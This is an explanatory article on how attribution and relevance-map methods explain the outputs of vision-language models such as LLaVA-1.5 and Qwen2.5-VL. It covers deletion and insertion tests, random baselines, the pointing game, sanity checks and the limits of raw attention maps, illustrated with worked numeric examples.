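# Explaining the outputs of multimodal generative models with efficient attribution methods

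## What an attribution explains and why it is expensive

A multimodal generative model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as images, text and sound. Much of the research on explaining these systems concerns vision-language models, which take a picture and a written prompt and produce text, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a report on a medical scan. The text alone doesn't show what the model based it on. A model that writes "umbrella" may have used the umbrella in the photograph, the rain around it, or only the words it had already written. Attribution methods are meant to distinguish these cases by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers usually lay the scores over the picture as a heatmap, or relevance map.

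Two people can correctly compute relevance maps for the same photograph and caption and get different results. Each map may also take minutes to compute, while a heatmap for an ordinary image classifier takes a moment. Both the differences and the delay come from how multimodal generative models produce text.

### From picture to sentence

LLaVA-1.5 is an open vision-language model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Later models have long overtaken it, but attribution researchers still use it as a test bed, partly because its design is simple. An image encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A small two-layer network, the connector, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then writes the answer. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has about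 7 billion parameters, and more than 95% of them are in the language model, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch becomes one token, the language model's unit of input, so an image becomes 576 tokens. The prompt becomes tokens too, each a word or part of one, and the language model receives the image and text tokens as a single sequence. The image tokens are often in the middle of the instruction, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) points out, so attribution code has to find their positions before it can draw a map.

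Newer models use other grids. InternVL3.5 takes a 448-pixel image and merges each two-by-two block of patches, giving 256 tokens per view, each covering a square 28 pixels wide (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). LLaVA-NeXT splits a large picture into several views and can reach 2,880 tokens in the set-up described in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). The count in Qwen2.5-VL varies with the size of the image. A method that scores tokens cannot produce a map finer than the model's token grid.

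The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and starts again. The probability of the token at step t is

p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens it has already written. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the probability of the whole response.

Inside the language model, each token has a vector, its hidden state, which the model revises layer by layer. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers in its image encoder, followed by 32 in its language model. Within a language-model layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and those before it, then adds content from those positions to the token's hidden state in proportion to the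 weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In the image encoder, every patch can draw on every other patch, so a patch token may already carry information about its surroundings when it reaches the language model. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A gradient measures how much a chosen output number would change if an earlier number in the computation changed slightly. A backward pass computes the gradients for all the earlier numbers at once, but for only one output number at a time.

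### A score for each part of the input

An attribution divides the input into d parts and gives each part a number for how much it contributed to a target y, the piece of output to be explained. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same definition for language models that answer from documents, and notes that it leaves "importance" undefined. The paper then defines importance by removal, so that a part's score should reflect how much the response would change without it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) had already found this idea in 26 existing methods, which differed in how they removed a feature, which model behaviour they tracked and how they condensed the results into scores. Methods based on attention or gradients may remove nothing, but researchers commonly test their maps by removal, so those tests still depend on how removal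 is defined.

Input attribution treats the trained model as fixed. Tracing an output back to the training examples that shaped the model is a different problem and uses different mathematics, which estimates how the output would change if a training example had carried more weight. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) links influential training examples to particular phrases and image regions inside them, information that an ordinary relevance map does not contain.

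Reading an attribution map for a vision-language model requires knowing which output it explains, which pieces of the input it scores and how those pieces were removed. A caption from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on these choices: "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves."

An attribution map depends on which part of the output is chosen as the target. With "cat" as the target, one would expect high scores on the animal, and with "bananas", on the fruit. Targeting the whole sentence gives a blend that includes the contributions of words like "is" and "with", which depend little on the image. Targeting a single token can cause a different problem. The model writes "perched" as two tokens, "per" and "ched". After "per", the ending is close to certain from spelling alone, so a map for "ched" may show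 almost no dependence on the image.

Whole-response maps therefore need some rule for weighting the tokens. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by how much more sensitive its prediction is to the image than to the text. In the sentence "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", it treats "woman", "floral" and "dress" as visual, and "the", "is" and "wearing" as mainly grammatical. The classification of "wearing" is debatable, since the verb would have to change if the woman were holding the dress. Chen and colleagues report separate results for "sensitive" tokens, those whose score moves by more than 0.2 when the entire image is masked. The two rules can select different words and so produce different maps for the same sentence.

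Attribution methods can score image patches, which are convenient because the model already uses them, but a regular grid cuts across the outline of a cat. Superpixels, which Chen and colleagues score, are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, and they follow edges better. Other methods use regions meant to match whole objects. The size of the piece matters because pictures are redundant. If one patch of fur is removed, the rest of the cat is still visible, so the model may be almost as likely to output the word "cat". A method that removes patches one at a time could therefore give every part of the cat a score near zero, while the same method would rank the cat highest if it treated the whole cat as one piece.

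Neo and colleagues measured something close to this in 4,318 photographs, each with a small object covering about 2–4% of the image. They replaced the tokens at the object's position with an average token. When they replaced only the object's own tokens (12.6 on average), LLaVA-1.5 left the object out of its description in 33% of cases. Including the ring of tokens immediately around it (33.4 in all) raised the figure to 72%, and a second ring (60 in all) raised it to 77%. When they asked the model directly whether the object was present, the corresponding figures were 15%, 51% and 64%. Replacing 40 random tokens had less effect than replacing the object's tokens and the first ring, so the number of tokens does not explain the increase. The measured dependence on the object's patches therefore varies with how many surrounding tokens are included.

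Removing part of a photograph means putting something else in its place, because there is no natural value for a missing part. Covering the cat with a grey box leaves a grey box in the tree, which is an unusual input for the model. Blurring the cat leaves a smudge of about the right size and colour, so the model might still output "cat". Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability is to average over plausible values for the missing part, given the rest of the input. For the cat, that means filling the gap with many likely continuations of the scene, some of which will contain a cat.

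Researchers on vision-language models mostly use substitutes that need less computation. In their tests, Bousselham and colleagues paint over pixels with the average colour of the dataset. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces tokens with the model's padding token, which has no content of its own. Neo and colleagues use the mean of visual tokens from 50,000 photographs, because visual tokens have much larger vectors than text tokens and a replacement of the wrong size could itself disturb the model. Blocking attention instead leaves the patch in place but stops chosen tokens from drawing on it. If only the direct link from the cat's patches to the position that predicts "cat" is blocked, the information can still arrive through other tokens that drew on those patches earlier.

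The experiment by Neo and colleagues allows a rough comparison between hiding an object in a photograph's pixels and replacing its tokens after the encoder has run. The researchers kept only photographs in which the model identified the object but failed to once they had covered it with noise, so by construction the model failed on every photograph when the pixels were hidden. When the tokens were replaced instead, the model failed to identify the object in only a third of the descriptions, probably because the encoder had already spread some information about the object into neighbouring patches. The two checks may have used different prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the two kinds of removal are clearly different experiments.

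### Keeping the response fixed

Suppose someone covers the cat in the image and generates a new caption with the model. The new caption might be "Green bananas hang from a tree" or "A kitten sits among some leaves". Neither gives a number to compare with the original, and the second is worded differently although its content has hardly changed.

Most perturbation methods avoid the problem through fixed-response scoring, which machine-learning papers call teacher forcing. They change the input, append the original response, and recompute the probability the model gives to each token of that response. Since every token is known in advance, a single forward pass yields all of these probabilities, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. If removing the region that shows the cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.2, that region's score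 is 0.7, or about 1.5 as a difference of natural logarithms.

Whether a method uses probabilities or their logarithms affects which words count most. Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of the target tokens, so no token can change the total by more than 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions by the drop in the log-probability of the whole response, so a single token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001 contributes 6.2 and can outweigh all the others. Yuan and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the response before converting back to a probability, which keeps scores for long and short answers comparable.

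When the response is fixed, a token's score measures only what the input adds beyond the preceding words, and leaves out what the input contributed through those words. For example, by the time the model reaches "bananas", the caption already contains "banana tree with green", which makes "bananas" a good guess even without the picture. Because of this language prior, the fruit in the picture may get a low score for "bananas" even if the model needed it to write "banana tree".

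### Faithful and plausible

Looking right is weak evidence that an attribution map is correct, even when the map highlights the cat for the word "cat". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

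*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a chest X-ray and a clinical note and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. One explanation method highlights hazy areas of the lungs, another highlights "cough" in the note, and a clinician would find both sensible. But the model may have ignored the X-ray and relied on the word "cough", which often accompanies a pneumonia label in training data. The highlights would look the same whether or not the model used the X-ray, so the clinician might wrongly conclude that the image had confirmed the diagnosis.

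A faithful map can also look like a failure of the method. If the model wrote "bananas" because of the shape of the leaves, the map highlights the leaves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between sources that cause a statement and sources that support it. The fruit supports "bananas" even if the model did not use it. When a model misreads its input, there may be no source that supports its statement, and only causal attribution can locate the part it misread.

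Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. A system that highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong would improve users' decisions, although none of its highlights would reflect how the model decided. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

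Researchers have no record of a model's actual reasons to check an attribution map against, so they use proxies. These are chiefly deletion and insertion, which remove or restore parts of the input in order of score and track the target's probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models and found the evaluation largely unsystematic.

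### Where the cost comes from

An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, and a simple gradient method explains it with one forward and one backward pass. A 100-token answer contains 100 predictions, and each can be explained separately. Since a backward pass starts from a single number, 100 separate attribution maps take 100 backward passes. Summing the tokens' scores first reduces this to one backward pass but gives only one map for the whole answer.

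The other problem is memory. With a short prompt, LLaVA-1.5 handles about 600 tokens, so a full table of attention weights for one head has 360,000 entries. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, for about 370 million weights in total, and a method that combines attention with gradients needs a gradient for each. At two bytes per number, the weights and gradients together take roughly 1.5 gigabytes, before counting the other intermediate values that a backward pass requires. Ordinary text generation does not need to store these tables.

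*FastRM* (Ben-Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) timed one such method on this model with a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Explaining 10 output tokens took about 15 seconds and explaining 100 took 14 minutes, about 56 times as long for ten times the tokens. Adding 90 tokens to a sequence of 600 lengthens it by only 15%, which cannot account for all of the slowdown, so some of it probably comes from the implementation.

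Changing the input needs no backward pass and little extra memory, but it takes many forward passes. Removing each of 576 patches in turn takes 576 runs. With fixed-response scoring, each run returns the probabilities of all 100 tokens, so the same 576 runs serve for 100 maps. Single removals miss redundant evidence, as with the patches of fur, but the number of possible subsets doubles with each added region, reaching 2⁶⁴ for 64 regions. EAGLE, the search method of Chen and colleagues, adds the best remaining region at each step and needs a new search for each target word. A search over N regions takes ½N² + ½N model runs. That is 2,080 runs for 64 regions, or about 436 seconds per caption on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. For 576 regions, the formula gives 166,176 runs, or nearly ten hours at the same speed.

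On the same captions and model, a gradient-based method called LLaVA-CAM took 22 seconds but used 47 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 18 gigabytes for EAGLE. Longer responses take more time and memory to explain, and some recent work tries to limit this growth. For text-only reasoning models, *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes how to compute one signed score per input token for an entire response, positive for support and negative for opposition, with extra storage that grows only in proportion to length.

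Attribution methods handle these constraints in three ways. Some use internal signals from a run of the model, such as attention weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate values in the network). Kibria and colleagues found that attention was the most common basis for explanations in the work they reviewed. Perturbation methods change the input, or block the model's access to part of it, and measure how the target changes. Trained predictors, such as FastRM, learn from maps that a slower method has already computed and then estimate new ones with little computation.

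## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

Deletion and insertion are the usual proxies for faithfulness. If a map ranks the regions of an image correctly, hiding the top-ranked regions (deletion) should quickly lower the target's probability, and adding only those regions to an empty image (insertion) should restore most of that probability.

### Deletion and insertion

The tests use one ranking and run in opposite directions:

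1. Generate a response, keep it fixed and choose a target in it, such as the word "cat".
2. Compute the attribution map and sort the regions from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For deletion, start with the whole image. Replace the top region with a neutral filling, such as grey or a blur, and recompute the target's probability. Replace the second region as well, and continue until the filling covers everything.
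4. For insertion, start with the covered image and restore the regions in the same order, recomputing the probability each time.
5. Plot each series of probabilities against the fraction of regions changed, from 0 to 1, and calculate the area under the curve.

A ranking scores well if its insertion area is high and its deletion area is low. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced these measures in 2018 for the attribution method RISE, and Yuan and colleagues call them RISE scores.

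Suppose the photograph of the cat in the banana tree has only four regions, and a map for "cat" ranks them in the order face, body, leaves, fruit. With all four covered, the probability of "cat" is 0.1. Restoring the regions one by one gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The area is the mean of the averages of neighbouring values, (0.35 + 0.70 + 0.825 + 0.875) / 4 ≈ 0.69. For deletion, the probabilities start at 0.9 and fall to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the area is (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.375.

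No ranking could reach an insertion area of 1 here, because the curve must start at 0.1 and end at 0.9. These endpoints depend on the model and the picture, not on the attribution method.

### The score of a random ranking

A ranking's deletion area equals the insertion area of the reversed ranking, because the two tests use the same pictures. After the first step of the deletion test, the face is covered, the other three regions are visible, and the probability is 0.5. The insertion test of the reversed ranking (fruit, leaves, body, face) produces the same picture after three steps, with the same probability. The reversed ranking has an insertion area of 0.375 and a deletion area of 0.69.

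A random procedure is as likely to produce a ranking as its reverse, so its insertion and deletion areas have the same average, whatever the model or picture. The informative number is the gap, insertion area minus deletion area, which averages 0 for random rankings and is 0.31 for the ranking in the example. A negative gap means that the reverse ranking would have worked better.

Chen and colleagues report an insertion area of 0.5298 and a deletion area of 0.5317 for LLaVA-CAM, the gradient-based method, on captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote. The gap is −0.002, so over these captions LLaVA-CAM's rankings were on average no better than chance. EAGLE, their own search method, scores 0.5970 and 0.4554 on the same captions, a gap of 0.14. LLaVA-CAM's areas are also almost equal on the tokens most sensitive to the image (0.4124 and 0.4115), so grammatical words that hardly depend on the picture can't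 explain its result. On captions from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-CAM's gap is −0.06.

Some maps could still be good when the average gap is near 0, because bad ones can cancel them out. Chen and colleagues also describe LLaVA-CAM as sensitive to the choice of layer, so it might do better with a different one. But the published numbers give no reason to trust its maps for whole captions from LLaVA-1.5.

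The size of a single area can also mislead. When LLaVA-1.5 answers questions from MMVP, a visual question-answering benchmark, LLaVA-CAM's insertion area rises to 0.7756, but its deletion area is 0.7745, so the ranking is still at chance level. Both areas are high because the model gives the answers higher probability than captions throughout the test. Areas also depend on which parts of the input the evaluator removes. On the MMStar benchmark, Yuan and colleagues report that the relevance-propagation method AttnLRP has a deletion area of 0.384 when they remove only image tokens and 0.219 when they remove prompt tokens too.

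Chance level is exactly 0 only if the two tests use the same filling and cover the same range. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods for video classifiers and included random maps, whose gaps were between −0.018 and −0.032. The measurement grid is probably the cause. Each test changed from 1/16 to 14/16 of the clip in steps of 1/16, so the model sees between 1/16 and 14/16 of the clip during insertion but between 2/16 and 15/16 during deletion. If the probability is 0.4 higher with nearly everything visible than with nearly nothing, this mismatch alone lowers the gap by about 0.03.

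### Other scores based on removal

Chen and colleagues add an average highest score, which is the peak of the insertion curve averaged over examples. The peak can come before the end of the curve, because some regions may make the target less likely. The score separates methods only weakly, because every insertion curve ends with the full image, so every ranking gets at least that image's probability. On the LLaVA-1.5 captions, LLaVA-CAM gets 0.6031 and EAGLE 0.6259, a small difference given how much their gaps differ.

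Deletion and insertion use only the order of the regions. In the four-region example, a map that gives the regions 50%, 25%, 13% and 12% of the total score gets the same areas as one that gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The drops during deletion were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which match the first map closely and the second badly. Magnitude-aligned scores (MAS) also measure how well the sizes of the scores match the changes in the model's output. Walker and colleagues proposed MAS in 2024, and Yuan and colleagues use it alongside the RISE scores. It matters most to readers who interpret the colours of a heatmap as amounts.

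A simpler test removes the few highest-ranked regions and reports the drop in log-probability. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes five regions to test VSTREAM, a small trained module that predicts attributions while a model reasons. On Qwen3-VL, the average drop is 0.10 for random scores, 0.29 for raw attention and 1.00 for VSTREAM. A drop of 1.00 means that the passage becomes 37% as likely as before. These drops are comparable only between methods tested on the same regions and text. The images have between 16 and 128 regions, so five regions can be almost a third of one image and 4% of another. The drops are also summed over all tokens in a reasoning step, so longer steps can have larger drops.

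The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether an attribution predicts the effect of removing many regions together. The evaluator picks random sets of regions, removes each set in turn and measures the drop in log-probability. The predicted drop for a set is the sum of its regions' scores. LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured drops, which compares their rank order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

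In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, random scores have an average LDS between 0.29 and 0.31 on all four models, rather than the expected 0. This is probably because the random scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. The more regions a set contains, the larger the sum of their scores, and removing more regions also tends to lower the probability more. Predictions and measurements therefore rise together even if the scores contain no information about which regions matter.

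A rough calculation gives a correlation of the right size. If each region has an even chance of removal and the effects simply add up, the correlation between predicted and measured drops is

Σ sₖeₖ / (√Σ sₖ² · √Σ eₖ²),

where sₖ is the score of region k and eₖ its true effect. With 50 regions, of which six have equal effects and the rest none, uniform random scores give about 0.30. A map with the same score everywhere would get 0.35. Region size may add to this, since Kang and colleagues sum token scores within each region for the methods they compare, and large regions tend to get large sums.

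LDS values from this set-up should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.3, the score of a map with no information. Raw attention is only slightly better at 0.40, while VSTREAM reaches about 0.70. The practical ceiling is also well below 1. Scores obtained by removing each region in turn, which takes far more compute, have an LDS of 0.72 because the effects of single removals don't add up exactly when regions duplicate or depend on each other.

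### Finding the object is a different test

In the pointing game, the evaluator checks whether the highest point on a map lies inside a human-drawn box or outline of the object that the word names. The score is the share of hits, which measures localization rather than faithfulness. If a model relied on the leaves to produce "bananas", an unfaithful map that highlights the fruit would score higher than a faithful map that highlights the leaves.

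In practice, a method can score much higher than another on pointing but only slightly higher on faithfulness. For object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, Chen and colleagues found that iGOS++, which uses gradients to optimize a mask over the image, hit the object's box 66% of the time, compared with 25% for LLaVA-CAM. But the gap between insertion and deletion scores, which measures faithfulness, was only 0.03 for iGOS++ and 0.003 for LLaVA-CAM.

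A map can also score well simply because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Trędowicz and colleagues tested a control map that always highlights the centre of the frame, whatever the video or the model. On 300 clips of people handling objects, its highest point fell inside a labelled box 70% of the time, the same rate as Integrated Gradients, an established method. Even random maps scored 44%, because the boxes cover much of the frame.

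Overlap with object outlines has the same limitation. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats overlap as a measure of plausibility and tests faithfulness separately, using deletion and insertion. Part of its overlap score rewards maps that are nearly blank for words such as "the" and "is". This is a reasonable expectation of how a model should work, but a model may not work that way. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025), which builds maps from attention and gradients, deliberately includes such words when mapping a whole response, because they can strongly affect what the model writes next and often have clear maps of their own.

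Attribution maps can also be compared with human attention. Shen uses VQA-HAT, a dataset of heatmaps showing which parts of a picture people used to answer questions, and reports a rank correlation of 0.25 between these heatmaps and GLIMPSE's maps for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Earlier work with a method based on iGOS++ found a correlation of −0.20 and concluded that vision-language models attend to different places than people do. The two studies used different models and perhaps different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. A low correlation could also come from either the model or the attribution method, and the correlation alone isn't enough to determine which.

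In one of Shen's examples, a model is asked what type of tennis court a photograph shows, and it correctly answers clay. People looked at the player, while GLIMPSE's map highlighted the orange surface and white lines. A measure of agreement with human attention would penalize this map, although the surface is better evidence than the player.

Human heatmaps can still predict well which parts of an image a model needs. Shen ran deletion and insertion on human heatmaps as if they were attributions, with scores scaled so that the blurred image gets 0 and the original gets 1. With up to 30% of the patches restored, the insertion area was 0.502 for human heatmaps, 0.424 for GLIMPSE and 0.249 for raw attention. Human heatmaps also did slightly better than GLIMPSE on deletion. On average, then, the model depended on much the same regions as people did. This supports using human agreement as a rough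 guide across many pictures, but for a single picture, particularly one where the model went wrong, agreement is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful.

### Objections to removal tests

The most common complaint about deletion and insertion is that they create unusual pictures. The probability of "cat" may fall because the cat is gone, or because the model handles such pictures badly. Researchers have tried several remedies.

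One remedy is to change only a small share of the pixels. Liang and colleagues report results after changing 10%, 20% and 30% of them, so most of the picture stays intact during deletion. This doesn't work for insertion, where 90% of the picture is still missing after 10% of the pixels are restored. Stopping the curves early also breaks the symmetry between a ranking and its reverse, because deletion then covers only nearly complete pictures and insertion only nearly empty ones. Random rankings no longer have equal areas under the deletion and insertion curves, so the evaluator has to measure their score directly.

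Shen starts insertion from a blurred image instead of a grey one. Some methods still had negative insertion areas after restoring up to 5% of the patches, meaning that the patches they ranked most important made the response less likely than it was with the blur alone. Those patches may have been irrelevant, or a few sharp squares on a blurred image may have disrupted the model.

Kang and colleagues test a region's importance by blocking attention to its tokens from every position, in all layers and heads of the language model, so no other token can pass on their information. This can underestimate the region's importance because it doesn't remove any information the image encoder has already spread to neighbouring patches.

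The choice between these remedies can change which method scores better. Trędowicz and colleagues tested two kinds of removal on video, replacing regions with the average colour and dropping their tokens from the sequence. They then weakened the step of their method that lowers a region's score when the model's layers disagree about it. On the Kinetics-400 dataset, the weakened version ranked regions within frames better than the original when regions were replaced with the average colour (by 5.2 standardized units), but worse when tokens were dropped (by 3.1). A small lead under one type of removal is therefore weak evidence that a method is more faithful.

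Random rankings hide as much of the picture as the map does, so comparing the two controls for damage that depends only on the amount hidden, but not for the effect of the hidden area's shape. Random rankings hide scattered parts of the picture and leave the cat recognizable, whereas a good map tends to hide it with one connected region.

A separate objection is circularity. EAGLE looks for regions that are sufficient for the target when shown alone and necessary in the sense that removing them lowers its probability. At each step r, its objective adds the probability with only the top r regions visible to 1 minus the probability with those regions hidden. For a single target token, summing this objective F(r) over all N steps gives

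(1/N) Σ F(r) = (insertion area − deletion area) + c,

where c is the same for every ranking of a given picture. In the four-region example, the left side is 1.51, the gap is 0.31 and c is 1.2. EAGLE therefore searches, one region at a time, for the ranking with the largest possible gap, and the gap is also what the evaluation measures. Its lead over methods that never saw this objective is partly built in.

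Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how large that part is. They ran EAGLE on captions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with each half of the objective switched off:

| Objective | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.6981 | 0.5253 |
| Necessity only | 0.6176 | 0.4613 |
| Both | 0.7006 | 0.4597 |

EAGLE's sufficiency term mainly improves its insertion score, and its necessity term mainly improves its deletion score. With the necessity term alone, EAGLE still has a higher insertion area than LLaVA-CAM (0.5605) or iGOS++ (0.5603), so some of the benefit carries over to a test that term doesn't optimize. With the sufficiency term alone, its deletion area is better than LLaVA-CAM's (0.5464) but worse than iGOS++'s (0.5072).

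How much the circularity matters depends on what "faithful" means. If it means picking out the regions that have the largest effect when removed, searching for those regions is the direct way to find them, and a high score means the search worked. If the tests are only a proxy for how the model uses the complete picture, a search can also exploit peculiar reactions to masked pictures. The peak scores make this a real possibility. For object words from the same Qwen2.5-VL model, LLaVA-CAM's average highest score is 0.8041. Its insertion curves include the full image, so the full image's average probability can't be higher than that. EAGLE's average highest score is 0.9194, so its chosen regions give the words an average probability at least 0.11 higher than the full image does. Those regions may leave out distracting parts of the scene, or the masking itself may help, and the insertion test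 can't distinguish these explanations.

VSTREAM has a milder form of the problem. Kang and colleagues train it to maximize the correlation between predicted and measured effects of random removals, then evaluate it by the same kind of correlation on new examples. For both methods, a more independent test would use a kind of removal that the method doesn't optimize for, such as blocked attention for EAGLE or blurred pixels for VSTREAM. The method of Liang and colleagues takes its scores from the hidden states of image tokens and doesn't optimize for any removal, so its removal results are more independent evidence. On Qwen2-VL, deleting the 30% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the log-probability of object words by 2.40, compared with 2.18 for TAM, an earlier method of the same type.

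Redundant evidence causes a third difficulty. Suppose an image is divided into four regions, A to D. A and B each show a bunch of bananas, and either is enough to give "bananas" a probability of 0.9. Hiding both lowers the probability to 0.1, while C and D don't affect it. Removing any single region leaves the probability at 0.9, so a test that removes only the top-ranked region would show nothing important in the image.

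Cumulative removal does better. The ranking A, B, C, D has an insertion area of 0.80 and a deletion area of 0.40. The ranking A, C, D, B, which misses the second bunch, has the same insertion area because A alone is sufficient. Its deletion area rises to 0.80, which exposes the omission and is a good reason to require both scores. LDS includes sets in which both bunches are missing, but it adds up the regions' scores, and the effects here are not additive. If each region has an even chance of removal, the highest possible LDS is about 0.82.

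None of these tests can establish which bunch the model used when both were present. Removal measures what the output depends on, and when two sources are interchangeable, the output may not depend on either one alone.

### Sanity checks and control maps

Two checks can detect some unfaithful attributions without removing anything from the picture. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the model learned, and may only trace edges or bright spots. The second keeps the model and changes which part of the output is being explained. For a caption, one could compare the maps for "cat" and "bananas"; if they are nearly identical, the method isn't explaining either word in particular.

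Trędowicz and colleagues ran both checks on VideoMamba, a video classifier that processes a clip as one long sequence of tokens. VideoMamba isn't a generative model, but the checks apply directly to generative models too. The table gives the results for clips of people handling objects. The gap is for ranking regions within frames, and the last two columns are correlations between maps, where lower is better.

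| Map | Pointing game | Insertion–deletion gap | Same map with random weights | Map for the runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 0.70 | 0.101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.44 | −0.031 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.281 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.205 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.451 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.364 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

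All four attribution methods pass the check with random weights. The centre map, which scores the same as Integrated Gradients in the pointing game, fails both checks by design. It still has a positive gap of 0.10, presumably because the action usually happens in the middle of the picture. A gap of 0.10 on these clips therefore beats random maps but isn't evidence that a method reflects the model.

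Similar maps in the last column can be correct, because a classifier's second choice often resembles its first. When the researchers compared the predicted class with a randomly chosen one instead, MambaLRP's average correlation fell to between −0.14 and 0.02 across datasets and model sizes, which suggests that its maps had shown evidence shared by similar classes. Layer-CAM's correlation stayed at 0.70 or above, so its maps look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain.

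They also tested the methods on clips of pure noise. On the model trained on the object-handling clips, MambaLRP's scores still fell strongly with frame position (correlation −0.72). VideoMamba processes the first frame's tokens immediately before it classifies, so MambaLRP gives early frames higher scores. READ's correlation was 0.07, about the same as for random scores, but it was −0.29 on the Kinetics-400 model.

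Passing such checks is only a minimum requirement. Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlations in both columns of the table but the smallest gap of the four methods, while MambaLRP has the largest gap despite a clear bias towards early frames. A tidy appearance is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the centre map gets a perfect score for the coherence of its highlighted cells.

### Checking a reported score

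- Look for the score of a random ranking under the same settings, and read the other scores as distances from it. If there is none and the deletion and insertion curves run over the full range with the same filling, compare the two areas; chance level is a gap of 0.
- Check whether the target is a word, the image-sensitive tokens or the whole response, and whether the test removes image tokens only or parts of the prompt as well.
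- Find out what replaced the missing regions and how much of the picture the test removed. Give small differences weight only if they hold under a second kind of removal.
- If the method optimizes or learns from removal effects, look for a test that uses a different kind of removal.
- Ask for both insertion and deletion, since redundant evidence can hide an omission from one of them.
- Treat pointing-game scores, overlap with outlines and human agreement as measures of localization or plausibility, and compare them with a map that always highlights the centre.
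- Check that the map changes when the model's weights or the target change. If it doesn't, a high score elsewhere is no reason to trust it.

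## Maps from attention, gradients and activations

Building a map from a model's attention, gradients or activations is usually faster than hiding regions one at a time, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work on a commercial system that returns only text. These internal values can also be large without affecting the output, so the maps need to be checked with deletion and insertion tests.

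### Raw attention

The simplest map for "cat" uses the position where the model predicts that word. It takes the attention weights from that position to the image tokens and averages them over heads and layers. The model computes these weights anyway, so the map needs almost no extra computation. But fast attention routines such as FlashAttention don't return the weights, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to rewrite this part of the model to get them in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*.

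Attention weights leave out the content that a head collects from each token, which comes from a separate value vector. A token with a weight of 0.5 but a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing, and a large contribution can lower the probability of an output word such as "cat" as well as raise it. Attention weights also leave out skip connections, which carry each token's hidden state past the attention step unchanged. Kibria and colleagues note that much of the information flows through these connections but that researchers have rarely examined them.

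Researchers disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions before vision-language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based importance scores, and very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each example while holding the rest of the model fixed, so a trained model might never produce them. They then trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that how far the attention could diverge depended on the dataset. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation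 depends on what one wants from an explanation, since a second possible explanation of a prediction doesn't make the first one useless.

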